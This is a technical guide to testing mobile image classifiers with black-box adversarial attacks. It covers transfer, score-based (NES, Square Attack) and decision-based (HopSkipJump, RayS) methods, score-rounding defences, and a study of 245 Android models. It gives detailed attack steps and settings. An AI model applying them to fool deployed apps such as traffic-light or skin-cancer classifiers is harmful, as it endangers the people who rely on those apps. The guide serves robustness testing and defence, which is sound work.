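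In a laboratory test, examples made on the parent alone fooled a flower classifier on 14% of 50 images. Using the two-class surrogate increased this to 36%, and choosing the most easily confused flower as the second class increased it to 44%. Networks other than MobileNet showed similar proportional gains but much lower success, at 22% or less.

Huang and Chen then found 53 Google Play apps with fine-tuned models and succeeded against 38 of them, or 72%. This is a model success rate, and the paper gives no threshold for how many images had to work for a model to count as a success. In the three apps it describes in detail, sample success was 94% for skin cancer, 76% for traffic signs and 56% for banknotes. Only 26 of the 53 apps did image recognition, and most of the others located or outlined objects, so at least 12 of the 38 successes were against models that were not image classifiers.

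On iPhones, the surrogate can be the same model taken from the Android version of the app. In *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied models in Apple's Core ML format, whose weights they treat as inaccessible. Of the 1,883 models they found in iOS apps, 332 also appeared on Android. They chose ten with Android counterparts, rebuilt the Android versions in a format that provides gradients, used these to generate adversarial examples, and sent the examples to the iOS models.

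Sample success averaged 70% on iOS, although the paper's introduction says 75%. It averaged 72% on the Android versions, where the attack had gradients from a rebuilt copy of the target. Transfer therefore lowered success by only two percentage points, as one would expect between near-copies. The attacks themselves limited success, since three reviewers also had to agree that the changes were hard to notice. Examples made on a public parent model averaged only 34% on the eight models that had one.

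Most of these studies used more access than a strict black-box test allows:

| Study | Surrogate | Access to the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | Public parent | Model file needed | 23% average sample success, 10 models |
| Cao and colleagues | VGG11 trained on the target's labels | No weights, but a modified app | 66.60% average sample success, 10 apps |
| Huang and Chen | Two-class model built from the public parent | Model file and list of class names needed | 38 of 53 apps |
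| Hu and colleagues | Android version of the same model | Android model file needed | 70% average sample success, 10 models |

Cao and colleagues came closest to a black-box attack because their surrogate learned only from hard labels. But they still had to control the app on their own device and find the code that called its model. They say this works only when the developer hasn't obscured that code. None of the four studies tested an attack by someone who could use an app only through its normal screens.

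### Working out why a transfer attack failed

The first check is whether the examples fool the surrogate. If they don't, the problem is the attack or its budget, and the result can't be used to judge transfer. If they fool the surrogate almost every time but rarely fool the target, the problem is a poor match between the two networks. For example, I-FGSM had a 100% success rate on the surrogate, Inception v3, but only 16% on the target, ResNet-152.

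One possible mismatch is that the surrogate imitates the target poorly. A tester can measure this by running both on pictures left out of the surrogate's training and counting how often their labels agree. On a flower app, Cao and colleagues found 20% agreement before training and 86% after training on about 690 pictures. Adding more pictures did little to improve agreement or the attack's success. The tester should count agreement separately for each class. If a traffic-light app answers "no light" for 90% of street photos, a useless surrogate that always gives that answer will still agree with it 90% of the time.

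Agreement is only a rough guide, though. Papernot and colleagues attacked a traffic-sign classifier with three surrogates, and adversarial examples from the least accurate one (60%, compared with 71% for the others) transferred at least as well.

A transfer attack can also fail because the surrogate and the target have different classes. ImageNet has a single class for traffic lights, so a network trained on it has no boundary between red and green. An attack on that network might change "traffic light" to "street sign" without changing the app's answer of red. A sign of this mismatch is that the examples easily fool the public surrogate but hardly change the target's labels. Huang and Chen attribute the poor results from parent networks in their flower test to this difference between tasks.

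Jalwana and colleagues found that attacks generally transferred better when the surrogates had more classes. With the same three network designs, the targets' accuracy dropped by 34% when the surrogates had two classes, 40% when they had 14 and 54% when they had about 25. The pattern was less regular when they reversed the roles and used ImageNet networks as surrogates to attack their own.

Sometimes the tester can't find pictures like the ones the developer used. Huang and Chen give this as one reason for their 15 failures, citing prostate cancer recognition as a task with too little public data. Another reason was a missing list of class names. Published success rates are a poor guide in such cases, because in nearly all of the 18 methods that Jalwana and colleagues listed, the surrogate shared the target's training data and classes.

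Or the target may really be harder to fool. Some developers use adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training images so that the network learns to resist them. Dong and colleagues attacked one such network using Inception v3 as the only surrogate and succeeded on 15% of images. With six surrogates, some also adversarially trained, they succeeded on 40%. A low success rate from a single surrogate is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

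## Testing with score-based attacks

When a transfer attack fails because the surrogate and the target don't match, a tester can search for an adversarial image by querying the target itself. A score-based attack uses small changes in the target's scores to guide that search.

Most such attacks combine the scores into one number, the margin:

L(x) = score of the correct class − highest score among the other classes

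If an app gives a red light scores of 0.50 for red, 0.40 for green and 0.10 for everything else, red's margin over green is 0.10. The attack tries to push the margin below zero, where the label changes.

### Measuring one pixel value at a time

The most direct way to find a slope without backpropagation is to measure it. The tester raises one pixel value slightly and queries the model, then lowers it by the same amount and queries again. This is a finite difference, and it is the basis of the attack that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *ZOO*:

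slope for value i ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ stands for a change to value i alone, and h is the size of the probe. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

Estimating each slope takes two queries. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so estimating one full gradient requires 301,056 queries. At 20 milliseconds per query, that takes about 100 minutes, and a ten-step attack would take almost 17 hours per image.

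ZOO estimates slopes for 128 randomly chosen values at a time, updates those values and moves on to another batch, rather than computing the full gradient. For large images, it can also search for a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, which has only 3,072 values, and enlarge it to fit the image. When progress stalls, it switches to a finer grid and samples most often from the regions that have changed most so far. With these shortcuts, ZOO matched the success of a strong white-box attack in Chen and colleagues' tests, but it still needed many queries.

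### Estimating the gradient from random directions

Another approach uses fewer queries by changing every pixel value at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) did this with natural evolution strategies (NES) in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. Deng and colleagues later used NES as the score-based attack on their Android models.

NES draws a random direction u, which has one random number for each pixel value, taken from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It queries the model at x + σu and x − σu, where σ sets the size of the probe. The difference between the two margins gives the slope along u. NES multiplies this slope by u and averages the results over m pairs:

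ĝ = (1/m) · Σ [(L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)) / 2σ] · uᵢ

It then takes a signed step of size η, much as PGD does, and clips the result:

x ← clip(x − η · sign(ĝ))

The clip keeps every pixel value within ε of its original and between 0 and 1. The minus sign makes each step lower the margin. For a targeted attack, Ilyas and colleagues instead raise the probability of the chosen class.

They used σ = 0.001, η = 0.01 and 50 queries per step (25 pairs), so a limit of 10,000 queries allows 200 steps. In their printed pseudocode, n is the number of directions, and each direction takes two queries, so a tester who sets n = 50 will use 100 queries per step.

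The arithmetic is easy to follow on an image with two pixel values, 0.50 and 0.40. Suppose the margin is 0.10 and its true slopes are 3 and −1, which the attacker doesn't know. Let σ = 0.01, η = 0.02 and ε = 0.03, and take two pairs:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction u | (1, 0.5) | (0.4, −1.2) |
| Margin at x + σu | 0.125 | 0.124 |
| Margin at x − σu | 0.075 | 0.076 |
| Difference ÷ 2σ | 2.5 | 2.4 |
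| Multiplied by u | (2.5, 1.25) | (0.96, −2.88) |

The average is (1.73, −0.815), which has the correct sign for both values. Pair 1 alone would have given the wrong sign for the second. The attack lowers the first value to 0.48 and raises the second to 0.42, which cuts the margin to 0.02. If the next estimate has the same signs, the second step changes the values to 0.46 and 0.44. Both are 0.04 from their original values, so clipping brings them back to 0.47 and 0.43. The margin is then 0.10 − 0.09 − 0.03 = −0.02, so the label changes.

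With two values, measuring each slope separately would have taken the same four queries per step, but NES saves queries on larger inputs. On a 224 by 224 colour image, 25 pairs give a very poor estimate of the gradient. By a rough calculation, which assumes a nearly linear network and slopes that follow a bell curve, one NES step lowers the margin by only √(25/150,528), or 1/78, as much as a step with the exact gradient. But the NES step uses 50 queries instead of 301,056, about 6,000 times fewer.

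The same calculation shows why testers usually prefer many rough steps to a few careful ones. Progress per step grows with the square root of the number of pairs, so using four times as many queries per step only doubles the progress.

### Random search: Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, do without a gradient altogether. The ℓ∞ version of their attack works like this:

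1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, set the whole square to either +ε or −ε from the original image.
3. Query the model once. Keep the change if the margin fell, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

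The first squares cover 5% of the image, so on a 224 by 224 image they are 50 pixels wide. The width falls to 35 pixels after 10 tries, 25 after 50 and 18 after 200, and reaches 3 towards the end of a 10,000-query run.

Except near black or full brightness, every pixel value is always at one end of its allowed range. In the two-value example, that leaves four possible images. If the attack starts with both values raised by 0.03, the margin is 0.16. Lowering the first value instead makes the margin −0.02, so the attack succeeds with a single change if it happens to pick that one. The other two combinations have margins of 0.04 and 0.22 and would fail.

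The shape of the changes matters because a convolutional network's filters are square. A square of changed pixels completely fills more filter positions than other shapes with the same number of pixels. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the changed pixels at random, the average number of queries on one ImageNet network rose from 73 to 339. Replacing the starting stripes with random noise raised the average only to 91.

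### When to use each

Square Attack is the better default for an untargeted test. It has few settings to tune and uses one query per iteration. If ε is a whole multiple of 1/255, such as 16/255, saving its images as ordinary 8-bit files doesn't change them.

Square Attack also works despite gradient masking, where a network's local slopes are flat or misleading although a larger change would still fool it. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on an existing handwritten-digit network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Under an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts left the network's accuracy at 36.0%, and Bandits, a black-box attack that estimates gradients, left it at 32.4%. Square Attack cut it to 2.4%. Gradient masking can also make slope estimates from NES unreliable. *NATTACK* (2019) found that NES's performance varied between networks, probably because the estimates become unstable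 where a network isn't smooth.

NES makes more sense for a targeted attack on a model with finely graded scores. Few random squares raise the score of one chosen class, and *RobustBlack* (2024) lists targeted attacks as a likely weakness of random search compared with methods that follow a gradient. NES can also send all 50 probes of a step as one batch, whereas each Square Attack query depends on the result of the previous one. That advantage disappears if the app accepts only one photo at a time.

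### Newer methods

Recent attacks save queries mainly by using information from outside the target model. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based attacks and found that score-based methods that used a surrogate model made more efficient use of queries.

A surrogate can be used just to set the order in which an attack tries pixels. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) ranks the pixels by the surrogate's gradient and works through them in that order. At each pixel it tries every combination of +ε and −ε across the three colour channels, which takes eight queries, and keeps the best. The margin can never rise, and errors in the surrogate's ranking only slow the attack, because every change is chosen using the target's scores. The method is precise but needs many queries. One complete pass takes 8,192 queries on a 32 by 32 image and 401,408 on a 224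 by 224 one, more than a full finite-difference gradient requires. On a phone model it is practical only if changing the first few pixels is enough for the attack to succeed.

Other attacks train a generator in advance. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, together with attention patterns distilled from other networks. Its targeted attack succeeded on 93.71% of images against DenseNet-169, an ImageNet network, with an average of 2.12 queries. Against DeiT-Base, a vision transformer, it succeeded on 64.05% with an average of 60.26 queries. The low average for DenseNet-169 means that most attacks on DenseNet-169 succeeded almost immediately, so the target's scores can have contributed little and the attack is close to a transfer attack. It also depends on training data that suit the target, so an app with its own classes would probably require a new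 generator. Wang and colleagues make this objection to trained generators in general.

A generator can also hinder the attack. In a demonstration in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), NES with eight queries per step fooled the target in only 10% of 100 runs. Each step of the diffusion model pulled the image back towards its original class.

Bayesian optimization instead makes better use of past queries. It fits a statistical model to the margins seen so far and uses it to choose the most promising untested image to query next. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024) starts the statistical model from a surrogate's predictions. *GRAPE* (2026) improves this kind of search for problems with many variables, but its image tests involved only 784 and 1,024 variables. They also used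 raw scores and perturbation budgets of 0.3 and 0.2, at least three times the Android study's 16/255. Attacking a phone photo with 150,528 values under a stricter budget is much harder.

### When scores come in steps of 1/256

All of these methods need small changes in the image to produce visible changes in the scores. Some mobile classifiers report scores too coarsely for this. For a model with 8-bit outputs, Google's specification fixes the scale of the final probabilities at 1/256, or about 0.0039, so the model can return 0.5977 or 0.6016 but nothing in between.

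Suppose a pair of NES probes changes the true score of the correct class by 0.002 in total. The model returns either no difference or a whole step, depending on where the score started:

| True score before the probe | True scores of the pair | Returned scores | True difference | Returned difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6015 | 0.6025 and 0.6005 | 154/256 and 154/256 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.6000 | 0.6010 and 0.5990 | 154/256 and 153/256 | 0.002 | 0.0039 |
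| 0.6015, probe ten times larger | 0.6115 and 0.5915 | 157/256 and 151/256 | 0.020 | 0.0234 |

The result is zero for 49% of random starting scores. Repeating a query doesn't help, because the same image always gets the same rounded score.

New random directions help only if some of them change the score enough to cross into the next step. In the first row, if a typical probe moves the score by 0.001 in each direction and the size of the movement follows a bell curve, about 6% of pairs will return a difference. The attack then needs about 850 queries per attack step, instead of 50, to get 25 useful pairs. If the typical movement is only 0.0005, about one pair in 6,000 returns a difference, and taking more samples is impractical.

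Larger probes are therefore the first thing to try. With σ ten times larger, as in the last row, the estimate is off by 17%, which hardly matters to an attack that uses only the sign of the averaged gradient. However, a larger probe measures the average slope over a wider region, which introduces a different error. For paired probes, this error grows roughly with the square of the probe size, so a tenfold increase makes it about a hundred times larger. A σ of 0.01 is still well below a budget of 16/255, but a σ close to the budget would give a poor estimate of the slope at the current image. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) found the same trade-off outside image attacks. Very small probes amplified the noise until every method failed, and very large ones biased the result. Taking more samples per step reduced the noise but left fewer steps within a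 fixed total number of samples.

A larger σ also keeps rounding from erasing most of the change in each probe. The usual 0.001 is about a quarter of one 8-bit pixel step, so if the tester sends probes as ordinary image files, rounding erases the change to about 95% of the pixel values before they reach the model.

In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) showed how much the type of probe matters. They attacked small-photo classifiers with ZOO and with SPSA, a close relative of NES that also changes all pixel values at once. Both attacks reduced the full-precision network's accuracy to zero. When networks rounded their weights and internal values to 2, 3 or 4 bits, ZOO left accuracy at 73% to 83%, while SPSA still reduced it to zero. ZOO's tiny single-value probes either stayed within one rounding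 step and showed no change, or crossed into the next and made the slope look huge. This is indirect evidence for phones, because the rounding took place inside the networks, at fewer than 8 bits, rather than in the final scores.

Confident predictions are harder still, because any true probability above about 0.994 is returned as 255/256 and any below about 0.002 is returned as 0. An attack that starts from such an image gets the same scores until a probe moves a true probability out of these ranges. ZOO also uses logarithms of the scores, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the tester has to add a small constant to the scores first.

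Square Attack is less exposed to this problem because its early squares make large changes. But it keeps a change only if the margin falls, so it discards improvements too small to alter the returned scores. This is most likely late in a run, when the squares are only a few pixels wide. Accepting changes that leave the margin the same might let the search cross a plateau, but it could also move the search in the wrong direction.

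Before changing any settings, a tester should collect a few hundred scores and check whether they are all multiples of 1/256. Some models return logarithms of probabilities instead, and Google's specification sets the step for these at 1/16. Converted to probability, that step is smaller than 1/256 for classes with a probability below about 6% and larger for classes above it.

### Hiding the scores as a defense

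A developer might deliberately round scores to hinder an attack. Rounding to two decimal places gives steps of 0.01, about two and a half times as coarse as steps of 1/256. An attacker can still get around this by using larger probes than steps of 1/256 require.

Adding random noise to the scores is weaker in one respect, because an attacker can average it away. In *Output Randomization* (2021), a white-box attacker who knew about the noise overcame it by averaging 10 to 100 samples. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) instead multiplies the raw scores by a random factor. A positive factor changes the probabilities but not the order of the classes, so the label stays the same.

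*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) describes a more active defense, which adjusts the scores to lead the search in the wrong direction while keeping them useful as measures of confidence. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describe defenses with similar aims, the latter designed for attackers who adapt to the defense.

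These defenses are limited because they must keep the label correct for the app to work. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* acknowledges that its method doesn't stop transfer or decision-based attacks, because it barely moves the boundaries between classes, but plays this down by arguing that such attacks are infeasible or inefficient in the real world. That argument is reasonable for a cloud service but much weaker for a model that runs offline on the attacker's own phone.

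Removing the scores completely has the same problem, because Ilyas and colleagues showed that an attacker can rebuild a rough score from labels alone. For a targeted attack, they make 50 copies of the current image, add small random noise to each, and count how often the model returns the chosen class. If it does so for 30 copies, the substitute score is 0.6, which NES can use.

Estimating the scores from labels alone takes many more queries. In targeted tests on an ImageNet network, the median rose from 11,550 queries with full scores to 2.7 million with labels only, and success fell from 99.2% to 90%. At 20 milliseconds per query, the median time per image rises from about four minutes to 15 hours. Hiding the scores can therefore make this method impractical for an attacker with little time. Later decision-based attacks search with the labels directly and typically need only thousands of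 queries.

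## Testing with decision-based attacks

An attacker learns almost nothing from hard labels near the original image. If a traffic-light app labels a photo "red", it will also label nearly every slightly altered copy "red", and the attacker can't tell which copies came closer to changing the label. Labels become informative only at the decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip them. Decision-based attacks therefore start with an image that the target already misclassifies, however different it looks from the original, and bring it closer to the original while keeping the wrong label.

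### The Boundary Attack

In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the first method of this kind to work on large image networks. The Boundary Attack has four steps:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values, and try again until the target's label differs from the original's. For a targeted attack, start from a photo of the chosen class instead.
2. Take a small random step sideways, which keeps the image at the same distance from the original, and query the target. If the correct label comes back, undo the step.
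3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original and query again. Keep the new image only if the label stays wrong.
4. Adjust the two step sizes and repeat.

The attack adjusts the length of its sideways steps according to how many land on the wrong-label side of the boundary. If the steps are short enough for the boundary to look flat, about half should land there. When far fewer do, the attack shortens the steps, and when half or more do, it lengthens them. It also shortens the inward step if that step fails too often, and it has converged once the inward step is close to zero.

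Random noise isn't always a usable starting point. The traffic-light app would probably label noise "no light", which works if the original image shows a red light but not if it shows an empty street. For the empty street, the tester can start from a photo of a red light.

The method is slow because each query only tests whether to keep one random step, and the discarded steps do not affect the direction of later ones. On ResNet-50, it took an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge, or almost seven hours at 20 milliseconds per query, though producing a barely visible change takes far fewer queries.

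### HopSkipJump

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the query results that the Boundary Attack discards. Each round has three parts.

The first is a binary search. The attack mixes the misclassified image half and half with the original and queries the classifier with the result. If the label is still wrong, the boundary lies between the mixture and the original. If not, it lies between the mixture and the misclassified image. Repeating this on the interval that contains the boundary leaves an image x just on the wrong-label side.

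The second part estimates which direction leads most directly into the wrong-label region. The attack sends B slightly altered copies of x and combines the answers:

v = 1/(B − 1) · Σ (φ(x + δu_b) − φ̄) · u_b

Here each u_b is a random direction of length 1, and δ is the size of the probe. The answer φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct, and φ̄ is the average answer. Because x lies slightly to one side of the boundary, +1 is more common, and subtracting the average corrects for this.

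Finally, the attack moves x in the direction of v. In round t, it first tries a step of length equal to the current distance from the original divided by √t, and halves the step until the label is wrong. The next round begins with another binary search towards the original. The ℓ∞ version uses only the signs of v, and its binary search limits the change to each pixel value instead of mixing the images.

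At the decision boundary, yes-or-no answers provide much of the information about the gradient that scores would. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the accuracy of gradient estimates made from these answers. With B probes at right angles to one another and d values in the image, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient averages (2(B − 1)/π + 1)/d. Exact slopes along the same probes would give B/d. For 100 probes, labels give about 64/d and exact slopes give 100/d, so labels achieve nearly two-thirds of the accuracy of exact slopes by this measure.

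Either way, the estimated gradient direction is very rough, with a cosine similarity to the true gradient of only about 0.02 for a 224 by 224 colour image. HopSkipJump uses 100√t probes in round t, plus about 26 queries for each binary search on such an image under ℓ2, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds.

### One round in two dimensions

The two-value image from the NES example has values of 0.50 and 0.40, a margin of 0.10 and slopes of 3 and −1. A decision-based attacker learns only whether the label is correct. If the attack starts from a misclassified image at (0.30, 0.30), a distance of 0.224 from the original, six binary-search queries move the image to (0.459, 0.380), a distance of 0.045.

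The attack then sends four probes with δ = 0.01:

| Direction u | Label | φ | φ · u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.80) | Correct | −1 | (−0.60, −0.80) |
| (−0.80, 0.60) | Wrong | +1 | (−0.80, 0.60) |
| (0.28, −0.96) | Correct | −1 | (−0.28, 0.96) |
| (−0.96, −0.28) | Wrong | +1 | (−0.96, −0.28) |

The average answer is zero, so v is the sum of the last column divided by 3, or (−0.88, 0.16). This is only 8 degrees off the true direction, (−3, 1). A step of length 0.045 leads to (0.415, 0.388), where the label is still wrong, so the attack doesn't need to halve the step. Six more binary-search queries bring the image to (0.464, 0.395).

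The distance is 0.036 after 17 queries. The closest point on the boundary is 0.032 away, so later rounds can reduce the distance by only about 0.004.

### Why a wrong label may still miss the budget

A decision-based attack starts with a misclassified image and keeps it misclassified at every step. If a test counted any wrong label as a success, the attack would succeed almost every time. Success therefore has to mean that the image gets within the perturbation budget before the queries run out. Readers need to know whether a published count uses this criterion before they interpret it, and this includes the Boundary Attack counts for the 245 Android models.

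Testing is harder when the attack and the test use different norms. The Boundary Attack reduces the ℓ2 distance, but many tests set an ℓ∞ limit, such as 16/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 16/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of √150,528 × 16/255, or about 24.3. Changing all three colour values of only ten pixels by 0.5 gives an ℓ2 distance of √30 × 0.5, or about 2.7. This is roughly a ninth of the first distance, but each changed value moves by about eight times the ℓ∞ limit.

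Even a perfect ℓ2 search can therefore end at an image that isn't the closest under ℓ∞. In the two-value example, the closest boundary point under ℓ2 is (0.47, 0.41), where the largest change is 0.03. Under ℓ∞ it is (0.475, 0.425), where both values change by 0.025. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.027, the first image exceeds the budget, although there are misclassified images within it.

With more queries, the Boundary Attack can meet an ℓ∞ limit, because its noise usually covers the whole image. In Chen and colleagues' untargeted tests on an ImageNet network, the median largest change to a pixel value was 0.234 after 5,000 queries, nearly four times the limit of 16/255. After 20,000 queries it was 0.030, well within the limit, and the median ℓ2 length was 2.71. If the ratio between these two measures stays the same, an image from this attack needs an ℓ2 length below about 6 to meet the ℓ∞ limit,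 a quarter of the maximum length that limit allows.

Some variants don't recover in this way. In *Transferability of White-box Perturbations*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested several attacks on four ImageNet networks, with at most 4,000 queries per image. The Biased Boundary Attack, which uses a surrogate's gradients to guide its steps, succeeded on 95% to 99.6% of images under the ℓ2 limit, but on none under an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255.

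The ℓ2 limit of 16.4 was not especially large for images of 299 by 299 pixels, where changing every value by 16/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 32.5. Shen and colleagues explain that the attack adds strong noise to small areas. Its largest change stayed close to 1, so at least one value moved across almost the whole range from black to full brightness.

### RayS: searching under ℓ∞

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) avoids the mismatch by considering only changes that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount, r. The ℓ∞ size of such a change is r, apart from clipping at black and full brightness. The attack looks for the pattern of ups and downs that changes the label at the smallest r.

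The attack begins with a pattern that raises every value, then flips the signs of the whole image, of each half, of each quarter, and so on. It first tests each new pattern with one query at the smallest r found so far. If the model still returns the correct label, the pattern probably won't work at a smaller r, and the attack discards it. Otherwise, a binary search finds the new, smaller r.

The two-value image takes only three patterns:

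| Pattern | Label at the best r so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower both values | Wrong | Boundary at r = 0.05; keep |
| Raise the first, lower the second | Correct | Discard after one query |
| Lower the first, raise the second | Wrong | Boundary at r = 0.025; keep |

The last pattern is the best possible under ℓ∞. A real image has 2^150,528 possible patterns, and the attack tries only a tiny fraction of them. Flipping whole blocks helps because neighbouring pixels often have similar slopes.

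For an untargeted test with an ℓ∞ budget, RayS is a better first choice than the Boundary Attack. Its published advantage over HopSkipJump is less certain. With up to 10,000 queries on ResNet-50 and a budget of 0.05, Chen and Gu report success on 99.8% of images for RayS and 19.9% for HopSkipJump. But in the HopSkipJump paper, the median ℓ∞ change on a ResNet-50 was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so more than half of those images were well within 0.05. The 19.9% may be due more to Chen and Gu's test settings than to a limit of HopSkipJump.

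Decision-based attacks can also expose models that only appear robust. One network trained with a defense called feature scattering classified 72.8% of small photos correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, but only 44.5% under RayS, which, like Square Attack, doesn't rely on gradients. Brendel and colleagues saw a similar effect with defensive distillation, a training method that flattens a network's gradients. FGSM failed completely on their distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack still found small perturbations.

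### Using surrogates to save queries

An attacker with a reasonable surrogate doesn't have to start from noise or an unrelated photo. The Dispersed Sampling Attack, which Shen and colleagues introduced in their 2024 paper, uses surrogates to make many different candidates and lets the target's labels choose among them:

1. Add random noise to the original image and choose a surrogate.
2. Choose a limit on the size of the change at random, and use MI-FGSM to attack the surrogate within that limit.
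3. Send the result to the target. If the label is wrong and the image is closer to the original than the best one so far, keep it. Later candidates then have to be smaller.
4. Choose surrogates more often if their candidates have fooled the target.
5. After about 100 candidates per surrogate, pass the best image to an ordinary decision-based attack for further improvement.

The added noise matters because it changes the surrogate's gradients, so each attempt ends in a different place. With just five attempts per image, it raised the success rate of MI-FGSM by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The attack also coped much better with the change of norm than the methods that take their steps along the boundary:

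| Attack | Success under ℓ2 | Success under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Biased Boundary Attack | 95–99.6% | 0% |
| BAODS, a Boundary Attack with steps guided by surrogates | 95–99% | 2–7% |
| HybridAttack, which starts from a transfer example | 85–97% | 64–76% |
| Dispersed Sampling Attack | 99–99.9% | 91–97% |

These are the ranges across the four networks, with the limits described earlier. HybridAttack and the Dispersed Sampling Attack probably do better under ℓ∞ because their starting images come from a surrogate attack that spreads small changes over the whole image.

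The surrogates and targets in this test were trained on the same images. When Shen and colleagues split the ImageNet training images between surrogates and targets, the Dispersed Sampling Attack still succeeded on 82% to 95% of images under ℓ∞. However, both halves contained the same 1,000 classes, so this second test did not include the class mismatch that hampers transfer attacks on phone apps. If the surrogates are useless, the attack can still use ordinary search.

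### Leading methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to improve both the search and the starting point. Xu and colleagues' ARS-OPT searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest under ℓ2. It accumulates earlier estimates, much as MI-FGSM does, and uses them to look ahead before estimating the next gradient. A variant, PARS-OPT, adds gradients from surrogate models.

Its results give a good idea of what a surrogate is worth. These are average ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on Swin Transformer, a vision transformer:

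| Surrogates | After 2,000 queries | After 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 7.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 29.3 | 5.0 |
| ResNet-50 and ConViT, a vision transformer | 12.7 | 3.2 |

The gain was much larger when one of the surrogates resembled the target, and the absolute gain was largest early on. Surrogates were less useful in targeted attacks. By 20,000 queries, a version without surrogates that drew its probes on a coarse 56 by 56 grid had reached 3.8, while the version with two surrogates had reached 6.9.

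*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which focuses on choosing a good starting direction for attacks with ℓ∞ budgets. It measures which patterns, from coarse to fine, vary most in the original image and adds noise with the same balance, which requires no queries and no surrogate model. On ResNet-50, the average ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary was 0.078 in this direction, compared with 0.518 in RayS's starting direction and 0.363 for one type of random noise. DPAttack therefore starts close to a budget of 16/255 (0.063). It then flips groups of neighbouring values that share a sign, to avoid breaking up a useful pattern.

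Targeted attacks must first find a direction that reaches the chosen class, and most directions never do. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, built a direction from a photo of the target class by recording only whether each of its values was higher or lower than in the original. Moving the original in that direction reached the target class in 10% of ImageNet trials, compared with 0.5% when the photo came from another class. GuidedRay varies the target-class photos, tests each resulting direction with one query, and switches to RayS's search once a direction reaches the target class.

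### How failure shows itself

A tester should record the ℓ2 distance and the largest single change throughout a run, because a final count of failures doesn't show what went wrong.

If both numbers are still falling when the queries run out, the attack needed more queries. HopSkipJump was still improving after 25,000 queries on ImageNet, so a failure after 1,000 queries is weak evidence that a model is robust.

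If both the ℓ2 distance and the largest pixel change have levelled off above the budget, the attack is stuck. A new start is worth trying, especially for a targeted attack, since Chen and colleagues warn that an arbitrary photo of the target class can lead HopSkipJump to a poor solution. It won't always help, because when Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, the runs ended at two different solutions with similar distances. If the ℓ2 distance keeps falling but the largest pixel change doesn't, the norm is the likely cause, and the tester should switch to an ℓ∞ method.

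Sometimes an attack uses up its queries looking for a starting image. In the GuidedRay experiment, Yuan and colleagues checked each pattern at 200 strengths. If 10% of patterns worked, finding the first usable one this way would take about 2,000 queries. The log would have no valid starting image for much of the run, or a good one only near the end.

Rounding to 8-bit image files can stall HopSkipJump even more easily than NES. HopSkipJump sets its probe size, δ, to the distance before the binary search divided by the number of values in the image. At a distance of 10, the typical change to each value is about 0.0000002, so nearly every probe may return the same label unless the tester makes the probes larger. The tester also needs to check the finished image after saving it, because it lies so close to the boundary that rounding may restore the correct label.

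If an app gives no answer when its confidence is low, the attack may stop at "not recognized" without reaching a wrong class. Brendel and colleagues counted a missing answer as a success in their tests of a commercial service. For a traffic-light app, no answer and a false green are very different failures, so the tester should decide beforehand which count as a successful attack.

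## Comparing success rates across 245 mobile models

Most published tests on mobile models cover only one of the three kinds of black-box attack. Deng and colleagues tested one attack of each kind on 245 models from real Android apps. They report that the score-based attack defeated 43 models, the decision-based attack 33 and the transfer attack 12, and they call the score-based attack the most effective. But they give transfer results for only 68 of the models. On those 68, the counts for the three attacks are 12, 13 and 12, too close to support any ranking.

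### How the study tested each model

Between May 2020 and October 2021, the researchers collected 62,583 apps, 22,632 of them from Google Play and the rest from other stores. Their tool, AdvDroid, flagged 5,573 apps as possibly using neural networks and found model files in 568. After two weeks of checking by hand, they threw out 31 files that only looked like models, which left 960. Many apps contained the same models, and removing the duplicates left 245.

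AdvDroid needed each model's class names to find suitable test pictures. About half of the 960 models came with a file listing these names. For others, the tool read the names from the app's code, such as the lines that control whether the app shows a red, green or yellow light.

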